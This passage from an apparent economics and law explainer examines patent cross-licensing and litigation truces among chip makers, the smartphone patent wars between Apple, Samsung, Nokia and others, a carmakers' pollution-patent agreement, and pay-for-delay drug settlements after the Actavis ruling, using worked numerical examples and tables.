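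Texas Instruments used these victories to charge other companies more, and earned almost $2 billion from licensing its chip patents between 1986 and 1993. Around 1987, IBM raised its rates from 1 per cent to between 1 and 5 per cent of the sales of products that used its patents. The companies went on signing cross-licences, but those with few patents now paid more for them. Some bought patents to improve their position. After Hyundai and Texas Instruments failed to agree on a renewal in 1991, Hyundai sued over five patents, four of which it had bought from outside inventors.

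Intel and AMD fought for years over whether AMD could copy Intel's newer processors, and settled in 1995. They then signed a series of cross-licences, including the *Patent Cross License Agreement* (2001). They removed several definitions from the copy they filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock-market regulator, so customers and competitors can't tell from the public version which lawsuits the two companies have given up.

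In early 2009, Intel accused AMD of breaking the 2001 contract by moving its factories into a new company with outside investors, and AMD accused Intel of breaking it too. Intel (2009) announced in November that both companies had dropped these claims in a wider settlement, which included AMD and Intel's *Patent Cross License Agreement* (2009).

### Why chip makers collected patents they did not value

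In surveys in 1983 and 1994, research managers at chip companies ranked patents among the least effective ways to recover the cost of research. They preferred to rely on secrecy or reaching the market first. Yet chip companies doubled their patents per million dollars of research between 1982 and 1992, from about 0.3 to 0.6. To find out why, Hall and Ziedonis interviewed managers at seven American chip companies and analysed the patents of 95 companies from 1979 to 1995 for *The patent paradox revisited* (2001).

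The managers said they wanted patents to trade. A chip can use hundreds or thousands of patentable inventions, and a patent owner who won an injunction could shut down a factory that loses millions of dollars for each idle week. A new factory cost about $100 million in the early 1980s and lasted about ten years. By the mid-1990s, it cost more than $1 billion and lasted little more than five. Companies therefore started to patent inventions they had previously left unpatented. One raised its applications from around 100 in 1993 to more than 650 in 1996, while its research budget stayed fairly stable. Some negotiators found patents so hard to value that they just counted them, which rewarded companies for patenting trivial inventions.

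The statistics fit this account. Hall and Ziedonis looked separately at 34 companies that were publicly traded before 1984. Until 1988, companies with more plant and equipment per employee did not patent noticeably more than others of similar size and research spending. Between 1989 and 1993, companies with 10 per cent more plant and equipment per employee had 5 to 6 per cent more patents. Over the same period, the link between research spending per employee and patents almost disappeared.

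Hall and Ziedonis call the result "patent portfolio races". In the truce model, each new patent increases *h*, the cost that a company can impose on a rival that sues it. If both sides keep adding patents, the truce covers larger claims, even though neither side gains an advantage. Companies without a portfolio are worse off. One industry executive estimated that a new manufacturer would have to spend $100 million to $200 million on licences for basic manufacturing methods and would get no useful technology from them.

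Companies founded after 1982 that design chips but own no factories were almost five times as likely to patent as otherwise similar companies in the sample. They used patents mainly to attract investors and keep competitors out of specialised markets. Stronger patents therefore helped some newcomers but made entry more expensive for others.

The study leaves out IBM, AT&T, Motorola and all foreign companies, because their accounts don't separate chip research from other research. These include some of the largest patent owners, so the figures mostly describe the companies that had to respond to higher royalty demands. The economists Kortum and Lerner had attributed the general rise in American patenting to more productive research. Hall and Ziedonis found little sign of that in their interviews, in which managers talked about applying for patents on more of the inventions they already had.

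### Which companies sue and which sign

Ziedonis followed 136 American chip companies from 1973 to mid-2001 and found that 56 per cent of them took part in at least one reported patent suit. Between the decade before 1986 and the years from 1986 to 2000, the number of suits rose by as much as 93 per cent relative to research spending but fell slightly per thousand patents. The rate per patent is misleading if companies patent to deter lawsuits, because each patent they add for this purpose lowers it.

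By either measure, design companies were involved in suits more than twice as often as manufacturers, and they usually sued other design companies. They don't own factories that an injunction could close, so they may have had less to fear from retaliation. They also competed directly with each other, so they had more to gain from winning.

Most disputes never become lawsuits. Ziedonis cites a 1994 survey in which British managers estimated that their companies settled 87 per cent of infringement disputes without a suit. Japanese managers estimated that notification or private negotiation resolved about 80 per cent of the complaints they faced. This suggests that many rivals who stay out of court have reached an agreement rather than tolerated infringement, which Lanjouw and Schankerman's court data could not show. But the survey counted only complaints, so it missed cases where a company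 kept quiet about a rival's infringement.

*Broad cross-license agreements and persuasive patent litigation* (Galasso, 2007) models which chip companies sign a broad licence straight away and which go to court first. In the model, companies learn about their position while they bargain. Those with large investments that they can't recover, such as specialised factories, have the least reason to sue and delay an agreement. Those with intermediate investments tend to start a wasteful suit on the way to a deal, which Galasso calls "persuasive litigation". Galasso (2012) adds that two companies sign a broad licence only if both have invested enough in equipment relative to their size, and that they agree sooner if they expect few future disputes. His data on cross-licences and lawsuits in the American chip industry support these predictions.

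These results suggest that cross-licences between chip makers depended on factories as well as patents. A company that could move its business elsewhere at little cost had less reason to sign one, even if it owned many patents. The results also mean that a lawsuit between two large companies does not always show that enforcement works, because the plaintiff may only want better terms in a licence that ends suits between them.

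### What customers gain

Cross-licences can help customers because many products need patents owned by several companies. The economist Carl Shapiro described overlapping patents as a "patent thicket" in 2001. Al-Aali and Teece (2013), in *Towards the (Strategic) Management of Intellectual Property*, argue that microelectronics companies need complex licensing arrangements to bring products to market legally.

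Separate patent owners can also charge too much in total. Suppose that a chip costs $20 to make, and that customers would buy 100 million chips if they were free and one million fewer for each dollar added to the price. If four companies each own one essential patent and license it to competing manufacturers, each maximises its own income by charging $16 per chip, and the chip sells for $84. A single owner of all four patents would charge $40 in total, which makes the price $60 and earns more than the four companies do together. The separate owners charge more because each ignores the sales that the other three lose when it raises its royalty. If the four companies instead make the chips themselves and license each other without royalties, competition among them lowers the price to $36.

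*The Anti-Commons Revisited* (Barnett, 2016) reviews more than a century of patent-sharing agreements and finds little evidence that patent thickets held back innovation. Companies usually found a way to share patents unless antitrust law stopped them. American industry's spending on research rose from 1.2 per cent of national output in 1982 to just under 1.6 per cent in 2011, despite the growth in patents and lawsuits. These figures cover all industries and don't show how much companies would have spent with fewer patents.

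Barnett expects agreement to be easiest when there are few patent owners and their patents are of similar value. The truce model predicts that rivals won't sue each other under the same conditions. The same agreement can therefore clear a patent thicket and protect both companies from challenge. For example, a licensee has little reason to ask a court to cancel its partner's weak patents, which the partner can keep asserting against companies outside the agreement.

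In *Does Licensing Resolve Hold Up in the Patent Thicket?*, Siebert and von Graevenitz (2008) tested a model on chip companies and found that companies agree to license future patents when they expect their patents to block each other. These agreements also weaken the companies' incentive to do research.

### Royalties, prices and newcomers

Royalties between competitors can raise prices, because each company treats them as part of the cost of making a chip. In a market with only two companies, they can set royalties high enough to reach the monopoly price. Jeon and Lefouili (2017), in *Cross-Licensing and Competition*, asked whether the same could happen in a larger industry where each agreement covers only two companies. It seems unlikely, since each pair would appear to gain by cutting the royalties they charge each other and taking customers from everyone else.

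They found that a pair does not gain. The royalty that produces the monopoly price is the monopolist's profit margin divided by the number of companies. In the chip example, the monopoly price is $60 and the margin is $40, so each of the four companies pays each of the others $10 per chip. Each company then has a cost of $50 per chip, $20 for production and $30 in royalties, and competition leads to a price of $60.

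Each company sells 10 million chips, so any pair sells 20 million. The pair's real cost is $40 per chip, because the royalty between its members stays within the pair. It earns $400 million from its own sales. If the pair secretly abolished that royalty, it would sell about 27 million chips, but the extra supply would lower the price to about $53 and the pair's earnings from its own sales to about $356 million. Its royalties from the other two companies would stay the same, because those companies wouldn't know about the deal.

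| Arrangement among the four patent owners | Royalty per chip | Price of the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Each licenses manufacturers separately | $16 to each owner | $84 |
| One company owns all four patents and licenses manufacturers | $40 in total | $60 |
| All make chips and license each other free | None | $36 |
| All make chips and pay each other royalties | $10 to each of the three rivals | $60 |

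This result depends on companies paying royalties whether or not they use the patented technology. If they pay only for what they use, a royalty can't exceed what the patent saves them. When patents are close substitutes, each one saves little, and the price falls towards the most competitive level. Jeon and Lefouili also assume that every patent is valid.

The result nonetheless weakens the case for an American rule of thumb. The agencies normally don't challenge a licence between companies that together hold at most 20 per cent of each affected market, unless its terms are plainly anticompetitive. In an industry of ten equal companies, every pair is within that limit, but in the model their agreements can still produce the monopoly price. The agencies are also concerned about entry. At their hearings, some participants feared that a network of cross-licences would keep newcomers out, while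 others said that the companies involved were generally willing to license anyone.

Choi and Gerlach (2018), in *Optimal Cross-Licensing Arrangements*, found that cross-licensing royalties can make it riskier for a firm to sue newcomers. In their model, firms A and B both sell in a shared market, where each needs the other's patents, and each also has a market of its own. If a newcomer enters A's own market, A can sue it for infringement, but the court might invalidate A's patent. A would then lose its royalties from B in the shared market but still owe royalties to B.

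The demand curve from their example gives simple figures if production costs nothing, the newcomer is as efficient as A, and profits are scaled to round numbers. A and B each earn 90 in the shared market under the royalty that maximises their joint profit, but A earns only 20 there if it loses its patent. Winning a suit against the newcomer would raise A's profit in its own market from 80 to 180. If A has a one in four chance of winning and would otherwise lose its patent, suing brings an expected gain of 25 (a quarter of 100) and an expected loss of 52.5 (three quarters of 70), so A does not sue.

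Without royalties, A and B earn only 80 each in the shared market, but A loses nothing there if the court cancels its patent. It therefore sues newcomers. A newcomer that must spend 70 to enter would earn 80 if nobody sued it, but can expect only 60 if A sues, so it stays out. A gives up 10 in the shared market to protect 100 in its own. Choi and Gerlach suggest this is why some competitors license each other for free. A regulator who bans royalties in order to lower prices may therefore encourage suits against newcomers.

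If the newcomer enters the shared market instead, a successful suit by A or B protects both of them, but only the plaintiff risks its patent, so each would rather leave the lawsuit to the other. In a patent pool, several owners license their patents as one package. *Cooperative Marketing Agreements between Competitors* (Tirole, Strojwas and Lerner, 2003) found that larger pools more often put one body in charge of litigation, perhaps because individual members have less reason to sue.

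### Intel's response to customers with patents

A supplier can also discourage patent suits by withholding information its customers need. In the 1990s, computer makers needed technical information about Intel's new processors months before the processors went on sale, to have machines ready in time. In June 1998, the Federal Trade Commission accused Intel of withholding this information from three customers that had asserted patents against Intel or companies that used its products.

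One of them, Digital Equipment, had sued Intel over processor patents in 1997 and settled within months. Compaq, which had sued another computer maker over technology that Intel supplied, also signed a cross-licence with Intel. The third, Intergraph, went to court, and a judge in Alabama ordered Intel to resume supplying it. The Commission argued that companies would have less reason to develop technology that competed with Intel's if enforcing their patents meant losing access to its processors.

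Intel settled with the Commission in March 1999, shortly before the trial, without admitting to breaking the law. The settlement barred Intel for ten years from withholding information or processors from an existing customer because of a patent dispute, as long as the customer didn't ask a court to stop Intel from making or selling its processors. The customer could still sue for damages. In the truce model, the settlement lowered *h*, because Intel could no longer retaliate commercially. But it also lowered *s*, the value of suing, because a customer that wanted this protection had to give up the threat of an injunction, the remedy the managers interviewed by Hall and Ziedonis feared most.

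Intergraph failed to establish in court that this kind of retaliation broke antitrust law. In November 1999, the appeals court for patent cases cancelled the Alabama order, partly because Intergraph did not compete with Intel in processors. But a public agency that did not need Intel's processors obtained ten years of protection for Intel's customers through a settlement.

### The carmakers' agreement on pollution equipment

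Cross-licences can also harm people who neither buy the product nor compete with its makers. In 1955, American carmakers agreed through their trade association to share patents on pollution-control equipment without royalties. In January 1969, the Justice Department sued the association and the four largest carmakers, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors. It alleged that they had conspired since 1953 not to compete in developing and installing this equipment, and that the patent agreement was part of the conspiracy.

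A device that cleans a car's exhaust raises the car's price but mostly benefits people other than the buyer, so a carmaker has little to gain from offering it voluntarily. It does have a reason to develop one if a rival might do so first, because regulators could then require the device and the rival could charge everyone else for its patent. Under the agreement, nobody could charge a royalty, so falling behind cost a company much less.

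Outsiders put pressure on the carmakers in California, where state law required exhaust devices once officials had approved at least two. The carmakers told the state that they could not have equipment ready before the 1967 models. In June 1964, California approved four devices from independent manufacturers, and the carmakers then fitted their own equipment to the 1966 models.

The carmakers settled in October 1969 without a trial or an admission of wrongdoing. They had to end the agreement and license their existing patents on the equipment free of charge to anyone who asked. No court decided whether the agreement had delayed cleaner cars. Sharing patents can also speed up progress, since every company can use a good device immediately. States and cities also sued the carmakers, but under American antitrust law they could not use the settlement decree as evidence that the companies had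 broken the law, because the government had settled before any witness testified.

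## The smartphone patent wars and how they ended

Phone makers had the same reasons as chip makers to avoid suing each other. A phone uses thousands of patented inventions, a few large companies sold most of the phones, and most of those companies could countersue. But Nokia sued Apple in October 2009, and the litigation eventually drew in every major maker of mobile devices, according to Insurance Journal's *Apple, Samsung Finally Settle Long-Running Patent Dispute* (2018). The last of the large disputes, apart from Apple's with its chip supplier Qualcomm, ended in 2018.

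The table lists the main ones. The International Trade Commission (ITC) is a US agency that can stop infringing products at the border.

| Companies | Who sued first | Where they fought | Main awards and orders | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nokia and Apple | Nokia, October 2009 | US courts, ITC, Britain, Germany | ITC cleared Apple over five Nokia patents, March 2011 | June 2011: Apple took a licence for a lump sum and royalties |
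| Apple and HTC | Apple, March 2010 | US courts, ITC, Britain, Germany | ITC banned imports of some HTC phones from April 2012 | November 2012: ten-year licence in both directions |
| Microsoft and Motorola (Google's from May 2012) | Microsoft, October 2010 | US courts, ITC, Germany | $14.5 million to Microsoft, 2013 | Late 2015: Microsoft and Google ended all their patent suits |
| Apple and Motorola (Google's from May 2012) | Motorola, October 2010 | US courts, ITC, Germany | A US judge dismissed both sides' claims, June 2012 | May 2014: both dropped their suits, without a licence |
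| Apple and Samsung | Apple, April 2011 | Four continents | US juries awarded Apple $539 million in one case and $119.6 million in another | August 2014 outside the US; June 2018 in the US, on secret terms |
| Nokia and Apple again | Nokia, December 2016 | US and European courts, ITC | None | May 2017: new licence and a supply deal |

### Apple against Samsung

Apple sued Samsung in California on 15 April 2011, accusing it of copying the iPhone's look and several of its functions. Samsung, which also supplied parts for the iPhone, sued Apple in South Korea, Japan and Germany a week later and in California soon after.

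Most of the money depended on three design patents, which protect how a product looks. One covered a black rectangular front with rounded corners, another a similar front with a raised rim, and the third a grid of 16 colourful icons on a black screen. The owner of an ordinary patent can usually recover its own losses or a reasonable royalty, but the owner of a design patent can claim the infringer's entire profit on the "article of manufacture" that carries the design. *Order Requiring New Trial on Design Patent Damages* (Koh, 2017) traces this rule to 1887, when Congress changed the law in response to a Supreme Court decision. The Court had awarded the owners of copied carpet designs six cents each because they couldn't prove how much of the profit came from the design.

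Under the rule, damages depend heavily on what counts as the article. Suppose a company sells 10 million phones at a profit of $100 each, $20 of which comes from the glass front. The patent owner collects $1 billion if the article is the phone, but $200 million if it is only the front. Samsung first argued that the article could be a part of the phone six days before the 2012 trial, and Judge Lucy Koh didn't let the jury consider the argument.

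| Date | What happened | Award to Apple |
|---|---|---|
| August 2012 | First jury finds that Samsung infringed Apple's patents and copied the iPhone's overall look | $1,049 million |
| March 2013 | Koh strikes out about $410 million, because Apple had used the wrong dates for when Samsung learned of the patents | About $639 million |
| November 2013 | Second jury reassesses the part that Koh struck out and awards $290 million | $930 million |
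| May to September 2015 | Appeals court rejects the claim about overall look, and Koh enters a partial judgment | $548 million |
| December 2016 | Supreme Court sets aside the $399 million for design patents within that sum | Undecided |
| May 2018 | Third jury reassesses the $399 million | $539 million |
| June 2018 | The companies settle | Secret |

All eight justices who heard the case agreed that the article could be a whole product or just a component. But they declined to set a test for deciding which applies, because neither company had argued the point in its briefs. The opinion gives a dinner plate as an easy case and a kitchen oven as a hard one.

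Koh chose a test that the US government had proposed. Jurors had to consider what the patent covered, how prominent the design was in the product, whether it was conceptually distinct from the rest of the product, and whether the part that carried it could be removed or sold separately. Samsung suggested damages of $28 million and Apple asked for $1 billion (VentureBeat, 2018). The jury awarded $533.3 million for the design patents and $5.3 million for the ordinary ones. *Apple, Samsung settle U.S. patent dispute* (Nellis, 2018) reported that Samsung had already paid the $399 million, so despite its win in the Supreme Court it would owe nearly $140 million more if the verdict stood. The companies settled about a month after the verdict.

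### Why the truce failed at first

In the truce model, a company sues when its claim is worth more than *d* × *h*, the discounted cost of retaliation. Phone makers differed widely in both the value of their claims and their ability to retaliate. Nokia had spent decades patenting mobile technology, while Apple released its first phone in 2007. Apple had patents on the features that made the iPhone popular. HTC had few patents, and Google, whose Android software ran on HTC, Samsung and Motorola phones, had little to offer them for their defence. Unlike the chip makers, these companies had not gone through an earlier round of licensing in which they could have traded patents.

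Samsung was much better armed than HTC, but its patents won it little in American courts. Many of them covered technical standards that every phone must follow, and Samsung had promised to license those on fair terms. In the 2012 trial, the jury awarded it nothing on its own claims. In the second California trial, in 2014, Apple asked for about $2 billion and Samsung for about $6 million. With a *d* of 0.9, a threat of $6 million would deter claims of up to $5.4 million. The jury awarded Apple $119.6 million and Samsung $158,400. These figures leave out legal fees and the suits abroad, where Samsung did better, but even a much larger *h* would not have deterred a claim as large as Apple's.

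The companies were also fighting over a new market, where a ban on a rival's phone could win customers who might stay for years. Steve Jobs, Apple's co-founder, threatened to go "thermonuclear" on companies that used Android, so he may not have been weighing gains and losses.

Samsung's position as a supplier didn't stop Apple from suing either. Samsung would have lost one of its largest customers by refusing to sell parts to Apple, so a threat to do so was probably not credible. Vasudeva and colleagues note that the two companies kept buying from and selling to each other after the 2012 trial. A commercial tie exposes a customer to retaliation only if the supplier would actually use it.

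The phone wars therefore show that an industry with few firms can still have many lawsuits. Having few firms made retaliation almost certain, and every defendant with patents did retaliate, but the threat didn't prevent lawsuits while the claims were huge and the patent portfolios unequal. The wars are weaker evidence about other kinds of law. Apple could collect Samsung's whole profit on a phone, while a company that sues because a rival has endangered the public can usually collect only its own losses, which may be small.

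### How peace returned

The companies that lacked patents tried to buy them. In June 2011, Apple, Microsoft and several partners outbid Google for more than 6,000 patents from Nortel, a bankrupt telecommunications company, offering $4.5 billion. Google then bought about 2,000 patents from IBM and agreed in August to buy Motorola's phone business for $12.5 billion. HTC bought the graphics company S3, which had just won a preliminary ITC ruling against Apple, and sued Apple over nine patents it had obtained from Google.

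These purchases gave the buyers less protection than the prices suggest. The ITC reversed the ruling for S3 in November 2011. Motorola had asked Microsoft for royalties that Microsoft estimated at about $4 billion a year, on patents Motorola had promised to license fairly. In 2013, a federal judge in Seattle set the figure at about $1.8 million, and a jury ordered Motorola to pay Microsoft $14.5 million for breaking its promise. The purchases may still have helped push Google and its rivals to negotiate, since even weak patents make a defendant spend money on lawyers. But the peace came years later, and other things had changed by then.

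The most important change was probably that sales bans became harder to get and keep. Since a 2006 Supreme Court ruling, American judges no longer order a ban automatically when a patent owner wins. In June 2012, Koh temporarily banned Samsung's Galaxy Nexus phone, but an appeals court lifted the ban in October. She refused Apple a permanent ban that December. Apple won one in the second case in January 2016, but it covered phones that were years out of date. Samsung also lost a ban in August 2013, when the US trade representative vetoed one it had won at the ITC against older Apple products.

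Weakening bans can restore a truce if bans matter more to the company that wants to attack than to its rival. Suppose suing is worth 200 to Apple, including 170 from the chance of a ban, and Samsung's retaliation would cost Apple 50, including 10 from a ban. With a *d* of 0.9, retaliation deters claims worth up to 45, so Apple sues. Without bans, the suit is worth 30 and retaliation costs 40, which deters claims worth up to 36, so Apple doesn't sue.

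Legal costs grew as the suits continued. iDrop News' *Apple and Samsung Have Finally Settled Their 7-Year Patent War* quotes a Bloomberg estimate of "hundreds of millions of dollars in legal fees" for the two companies. In August 2014, Apple and Samsung dropped their cases outside the United States without signing a licence. They continued only the US litigation, where the largest award was at stake.

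Apple and Google's settlement in May 2014 was closer to the unwritten truce in the model than to the chip makers' contracts. The two companies dropped their existing suits but said they had not licensed each other's patents, so either could sue again. Microsoft and Google ended their patent suits in late 2015 and, according to *Microsoft and Google make regulatory peace treaty* (2016), withdrew their complaints to regulators about each other a few months later.

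Some of the companies also tried to sue rivals without exposing themselves to countersuits. Apple, Microsoft and their partners had put many of the Nortel patents into Rockstar, a non-practising entity, which sued Google, Samsung, HTC and others in October 2013. But Rockstar's owners did sell products and were easy to identify. In December 2014, Rockstar agreed to sell its remaining patents for $900 million to RPX, which buys patents to keep them out of lawsuits. Google helped pay for the purchase.

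Nokia sold its phone business to Microsoft in 2014 but kept its patents, so Apple could no longer threaten Nokia's phones when the two companies fought over patents. Nokia sued Apple again in December 2016, and they settled after five months. Apple (2017) announced a licence for several years, together with a deal in which Nokia would supply network equipment and Apple would resume selling Nokia's health products. The deal meant that Nokia again had business that Apple could threaten.

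### What the settlements left undecided and what became public

The 2018 settlement left the main legal question only partly answered. Any court that hears a design patent case must follow the Supreme Court's ruling that the article can be a component. But no higher court reviewed Koh's test for identifying the article, or decided whether the third jury had applied it properly. In early June, Samsung had asked Koh to overturn the verdict. According to PLI's *Apple, Samsung Settle Patent Litigation*, the dismissal disposed of the pending motions as moot, because there was no longer a dispute to resolve. The companies dismissed the case permanently, so neither can reopen it. By then, the court's docket had 3,956 entries.

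Earlier settlements also came before courts or regulators could rule. The ITC was due to rule on Apple's complaint against Nokia in the month the two companies settled, according to Engadget's *Nokia enters patent license agreement with Apple* (2011). In April 2014, an appeals court revived much of the case between Apple and Motorola that the US judge had dismissed, and Apple and Google settled three weeks later. A trial might have shown what the patents were worth.

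The lawsuits did reveal private information. Samsung resisted giving Apple data on what its phones' components cost, and a judge penalised it for handing over the documents late. Apple could hardly have calculated Samsung's profits without them.

Apple's settlement with HTC became partly public because Apple was still in litigation with Samsung. Apple (2012) announced that its licence with HTC covered both companies' current and future patents and that the terms were confidential. Samsung wanted to see the terms because Apple was asking Koh for a permanent ban. If Apple had licensed to HTC features it claimed it would never license, Samsung could argue that money was an adequate remedy. Courthouse News reported that HTC vehemently opposed disclosure, but a judge ordered Apple to hand over the agreement in November 2012. Koh then allowed only the prices and royalties to stay secret.

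The version that Samsung filed ran to 143 pages, many of them blacked out. *Apple-HTC settlement unsealed* describes an arbitration procedure that Apple could start if HTC sold a "Cloned Product" that looked too much like one of Apple's. The contract allowed HTC to use pinch-to-zoom, and slide-to-unlock if the slider looked different from Apple's. It also contained a clause against helping "trolls", a hostile name for non-practising entities. 9to5Mac added that the licence appeared to leave out Apple's design patents, which would earn Apple most of its money from Samsung.

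No similar document emerged from the 2018 settlement. Samsung could obtain the HTC contract only because it was in court with Apple and could show that the contract mattered to its defence. After the last big case closed, nobody was in a position to do the same.

### Working together while suing

Phone companies kept writing technical standards together throughout the patent wars, much of it in 3GPP, an organisation in which hundreds of companies agree on how phones and networks communicate. *Dear Enemy*, by Vasudeva and colleagues, examines whether a patent suit between two 3GPP members made them work together less.

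Researchers counted the technical documents that pairs of companies wrote together in 14 working groups between 2005 and 2012, and matched the groups with American lawsuits over patents that the groups' standards required. For each pair in which one company sued the other, they compared the number of joint documents in the year before the suit with the number in the year after. They did the same for similar pairs in groups without a lawsuit, to account for changes that would have happened anyway. This part of the analysis included 94 pairs.

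Cooperation between plaintiffs and defendants rose relative to the comparison pairs. Vasudeva and colleagues estimate that a suit multiplied joint documents by almost six, from about one a year to about six, and that most of the effect lasted into a second year. This overstates the visible change. Their simplest calculation, without controls, implies that litigating pairs went from about 1.4 documents a year to 2.7, while the comparison pairs fell from about 0.9 to 0.4. More than half of the estimated effect comes from the decline among the comparison pairs. The matching favoured pairs that had recently been busy, and some of those might have slowed down anyway. The safer conclusion is that suing did not stop the companies from working together and may have brought them closer.

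Defendants also worked more with group members other than the plaintiff. A defendant wrote about 60 documents a year with them before a suit and about 150 afterwards. In the journal version, *The evolution of cooperation in the face of conflict*, Jones, Leiponen and Vasudeva (2021) interpret this as an attempt to steer the standards away from the plaintiff's technology. A defendant that does this harms the plaintiff in a way that court records don't show. Defendants that already had many partners increased their work with the plaintiff much less than those with few.

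The study didn't measure whether the companies sued each other less often afterwards, so more joint work doesn't prove that a truce followed. Phone makers also had an unusual reason to cooperate, because their products have to work on the same networks. Two companies whose products don't depend on a shared standard would lose much less if they stopped dealing with each other.

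## Settlements that remove a complainant

A settlement can harm people who had no say in its terms. If a lawsuit would have lowered prices, settling it keeps them high. If one of the companies was helping a regulator, the regulator may lose its best witness. Evidence on such settlements is usually scarce, but American law has required drug companies to submit theirs to the government since 2003.

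### How two litigants can share a monopoly

Suppose a patent gives its owner, the incumbent, a monopoly worth 100 in profit. A challenger wants to sell a copy and argues that the patent is invalid, and both companies think a court has a 50 per cent chance of upholding it. If the court strikes it down, they will compete and earn 30 each. Going to court is therefore worth 65 to the incumbent (half of 100 plus half of 30) and 15 to the challenger (half of 30), or 80 in total. If the challenger stays out of the market, they have 100 to share. Both do at least as well as they expect to in court if the incumbent pays the challenger between 15 and 35 to stay out.

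The extra 20 comes from buyers, who lose the chance of competition. With a straight-line demand curve like the one in the chip example, competition would be worth about 83 to buyers, so losing a 50% chance of it costs them about 42, more than twice what the companies gain. No one gains the difference, which is lost because some people who would have bought the product at the lower price go without it.

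The companies can reach such a deal however weak the patent is. If the patent has a 90 per cent chance of failing in court, the challenger accepts anything above 27 and the incumbent pays up to 63. If the chance is 10 per cent, the range is 3 to 7. A large payment therefore suggests that the incumbent doubts its own patent. A small payment is weaker evidence of this, because a settlement also saves legal fees. If each company would spend 5 on the case, the range in the first example widens to between 10 and 40.

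The two companies could instead agree on a date for the challenger to enter the market. Suppose the patent has ten years to run and profits arrive evenly. If the challenger may enter after five years and neither side pays the other, the incumbent earns 65 and the challenger 15, the same as their average results in court. Buyers get five years of competition for certain instead of an even chance of ten. The economist Carl Shapiro proposed in 2003 that a settlement should pass only if it leaves buyers no worse off than a court case would. This settlement passes, but it would fail if the incumbent paid the challenger to enter later.

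Paying challengers to stay out becomes harder when there are more of them. Palikot and Pietola (2022), in *Pay-for-Delay with Settlement Externalities*, studied an incumbent that faces several challengers at once. Suppose each of four challengers could expect 15 from suing while the other three stayed out. Keeping all four out would cost 60. The incumbent would pay at most 50, because it has an even chance of keeping the 100 at stake if it goes to court. It will probably license some of the challengers or fight.

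The incumbent can avoid this problem by promising each challenger that it can enter the market if anyone else gets the patent cancelled. A challenger that wins in court then faces four competitors instead of one. If five companies would earn 4 each, suing is worth only 2, and the incumbent can pay all four challengers to stay out for about 8 in total. A lawyer for Niche, a generic drug company that settled with the French drug maker Servier, said Niche did not want to "win the battle but lose the war" by opening the market to everyone. Palikot and Pietola conclude that a small payment combined with such a promise can harm buyers more than a large payment without one.

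The same reasoning applies to other kinds of complaints and lawsuits. When only a few companies could complain, the accused company can more easily afford to settle with all of them.

### Drug companies and the *Actavis* ruling

American drug law makes such payments especially attractive. A company that challenges a drug's patents to sell a generic copy usually has to wait about 30 months for approval if the patent owner sues. The first company to file a challenge can then sell its copy for 180 days without competition from other generics, which can be worth several hundred million dollars. Later challengers have less to gain and may also face a 30-month wait. By settling with the first challenger, the patent owner removes the one with the most reason to fight. Lawyers call the money a reverse payment because it goes from the company that sued to the company it accused.

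The U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Trade Commission v. Actavis, Inc.* (2013) concerned AndroGel, a testosterone gel made by Solvay. In 2006, Solvay settled with three companies involved in challenges to its patent. Actavis agreed to keep its generic off the market until August 2015, 65 months before the patent expired. Solvay agreed to pay Actavis an estimated $19–30 million a year for nine years, and the other two companies $72 million in total. The companies described the money as payment for services such as promoting AndroGel to doctors. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued in 2009, arguing that the services had little value and that Solvay was really paying the companies not to compete.

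Two lower courts dismissed the FTC's case because a valid patent would have kept the generics out even longer. Five of the eight justices who heard the appeal disagreed, since nobody knew whether the patent was valid and the settlement had ended the lawsuit that would have decided it. Justice Stephen Breyer gave the example of a patent that brings in an extra $50 million a year and has ten years left. Losing it would cost the owner $500 million, most of which would go to consumers through lower prices. A reverse payment lets the owner and the challenger divide that money instead. Breyer wrote that a large unexplained payment can be "a workable surrogate for a patent's weakness", so a court normally need not decide whether the patent is valid.

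The Court rejected the FTC's request to presume that reverse payments are illegal. Judges have to weigh each deal's harm to competition against justifications such as saved legal costs or a fair price for real services. In dissent, Chief Justice John Roberts argued that paying a competitor to respect a patent gives the owner nothing beyond what the patent already allows. He predicted that the ruling would discourage settlements.

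Drug companies must file these settlements with the FTC and the Justice Department within ten days of signing, according to the FTC's *Summary of Agreements Filed in FY 2008* (2010). Congress required this because brand-name companies had begun to pay challengers large sums. The table groups yearly counts from the FTC's *Overview of Agreements Filed in FY 2021*. The federal fiscal year ends in September, so the June 2013 ruling fell in fiscal 2013.

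| Fiscal years | Final settlements | With compensation and a limit on generic sales | The same, leaving out deals whose only payment was legal fees under $7 million | Last column as a share of all settlements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004–2007 | 86 | 31 | 30 | 35% |
| 2008–2012 | 543 | 134 | 101 | 19% |
| 2013 | 145 | 29 | 15 | 10% |
| 2014–2015 | 330 | 35 | 16 | 5% |
| 2016–2021 | 1,301 | 165 | 10 | Under 1% |

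The FTC counts small legal fees separately because it has itself accepted settlements that include fees of up to $7 million. Without those fees, the count peaked at 33 deals in fiscal 2012 and fell to zero in 2021.

The law seems to have driven both the rise and the fall of these deals. Companies filed none in fiscal 2004. In 2005, an appeals court approved a settlement of this kind, and in fiscal 2006 half of the 28 settlements filed combined compensation with a limit on generic sales. Roberts's prediction has not come true so far, since companies filed 199 final settlements in 2021, compared with 140 in the last full year before the ruling. Other changes in the industry may also have affected that number.

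Some of the payments may have changed form. In a post on its latest reports, the FTC's staff wrote that settlements had become more complex since the ruling. Between fiscal 2018 and 2021, 23 agreements covering eight drugs limited how much the generic company could sell. If the limit is tight, the generic company gains little by cutting its price, so it and the brand-name company can share the monopoly profit without a payment. The staff classify such terms as "possible compensation" because only an investigation can show what they are worth. The public also learns about the deals late, since the FTC did not publish its reports for those four years until January 2025, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Navigating Pharmaceutical Patent Settlements and Reverse Payments* (2025).

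Buyers can sue over a settlement that raises prices, but the cases move slowly. Hospitals and insurers in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey's *In re Revlimid & Thalomid Purchaser Antitrust Litigation* (2026) allege that Celgene ended patent challenges to its cancer drug by letting generic companies share the market at high prices. In September 2026, the judge refused to dismiss the parts of the case he considered. Law360's *Teva, AbbVie To Face Trial Over Niaspan Pay-For-Delay Claims* reports that a case over a cholesterol drug is also heading for trial, about two decades after the settlement it concerns. But Law360's *3rd Circ. Upholds Dismissal Of Lipitor Pay-To-Delay Case* reports that an appeals court upheld the dismissal of a similar case because the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring it.

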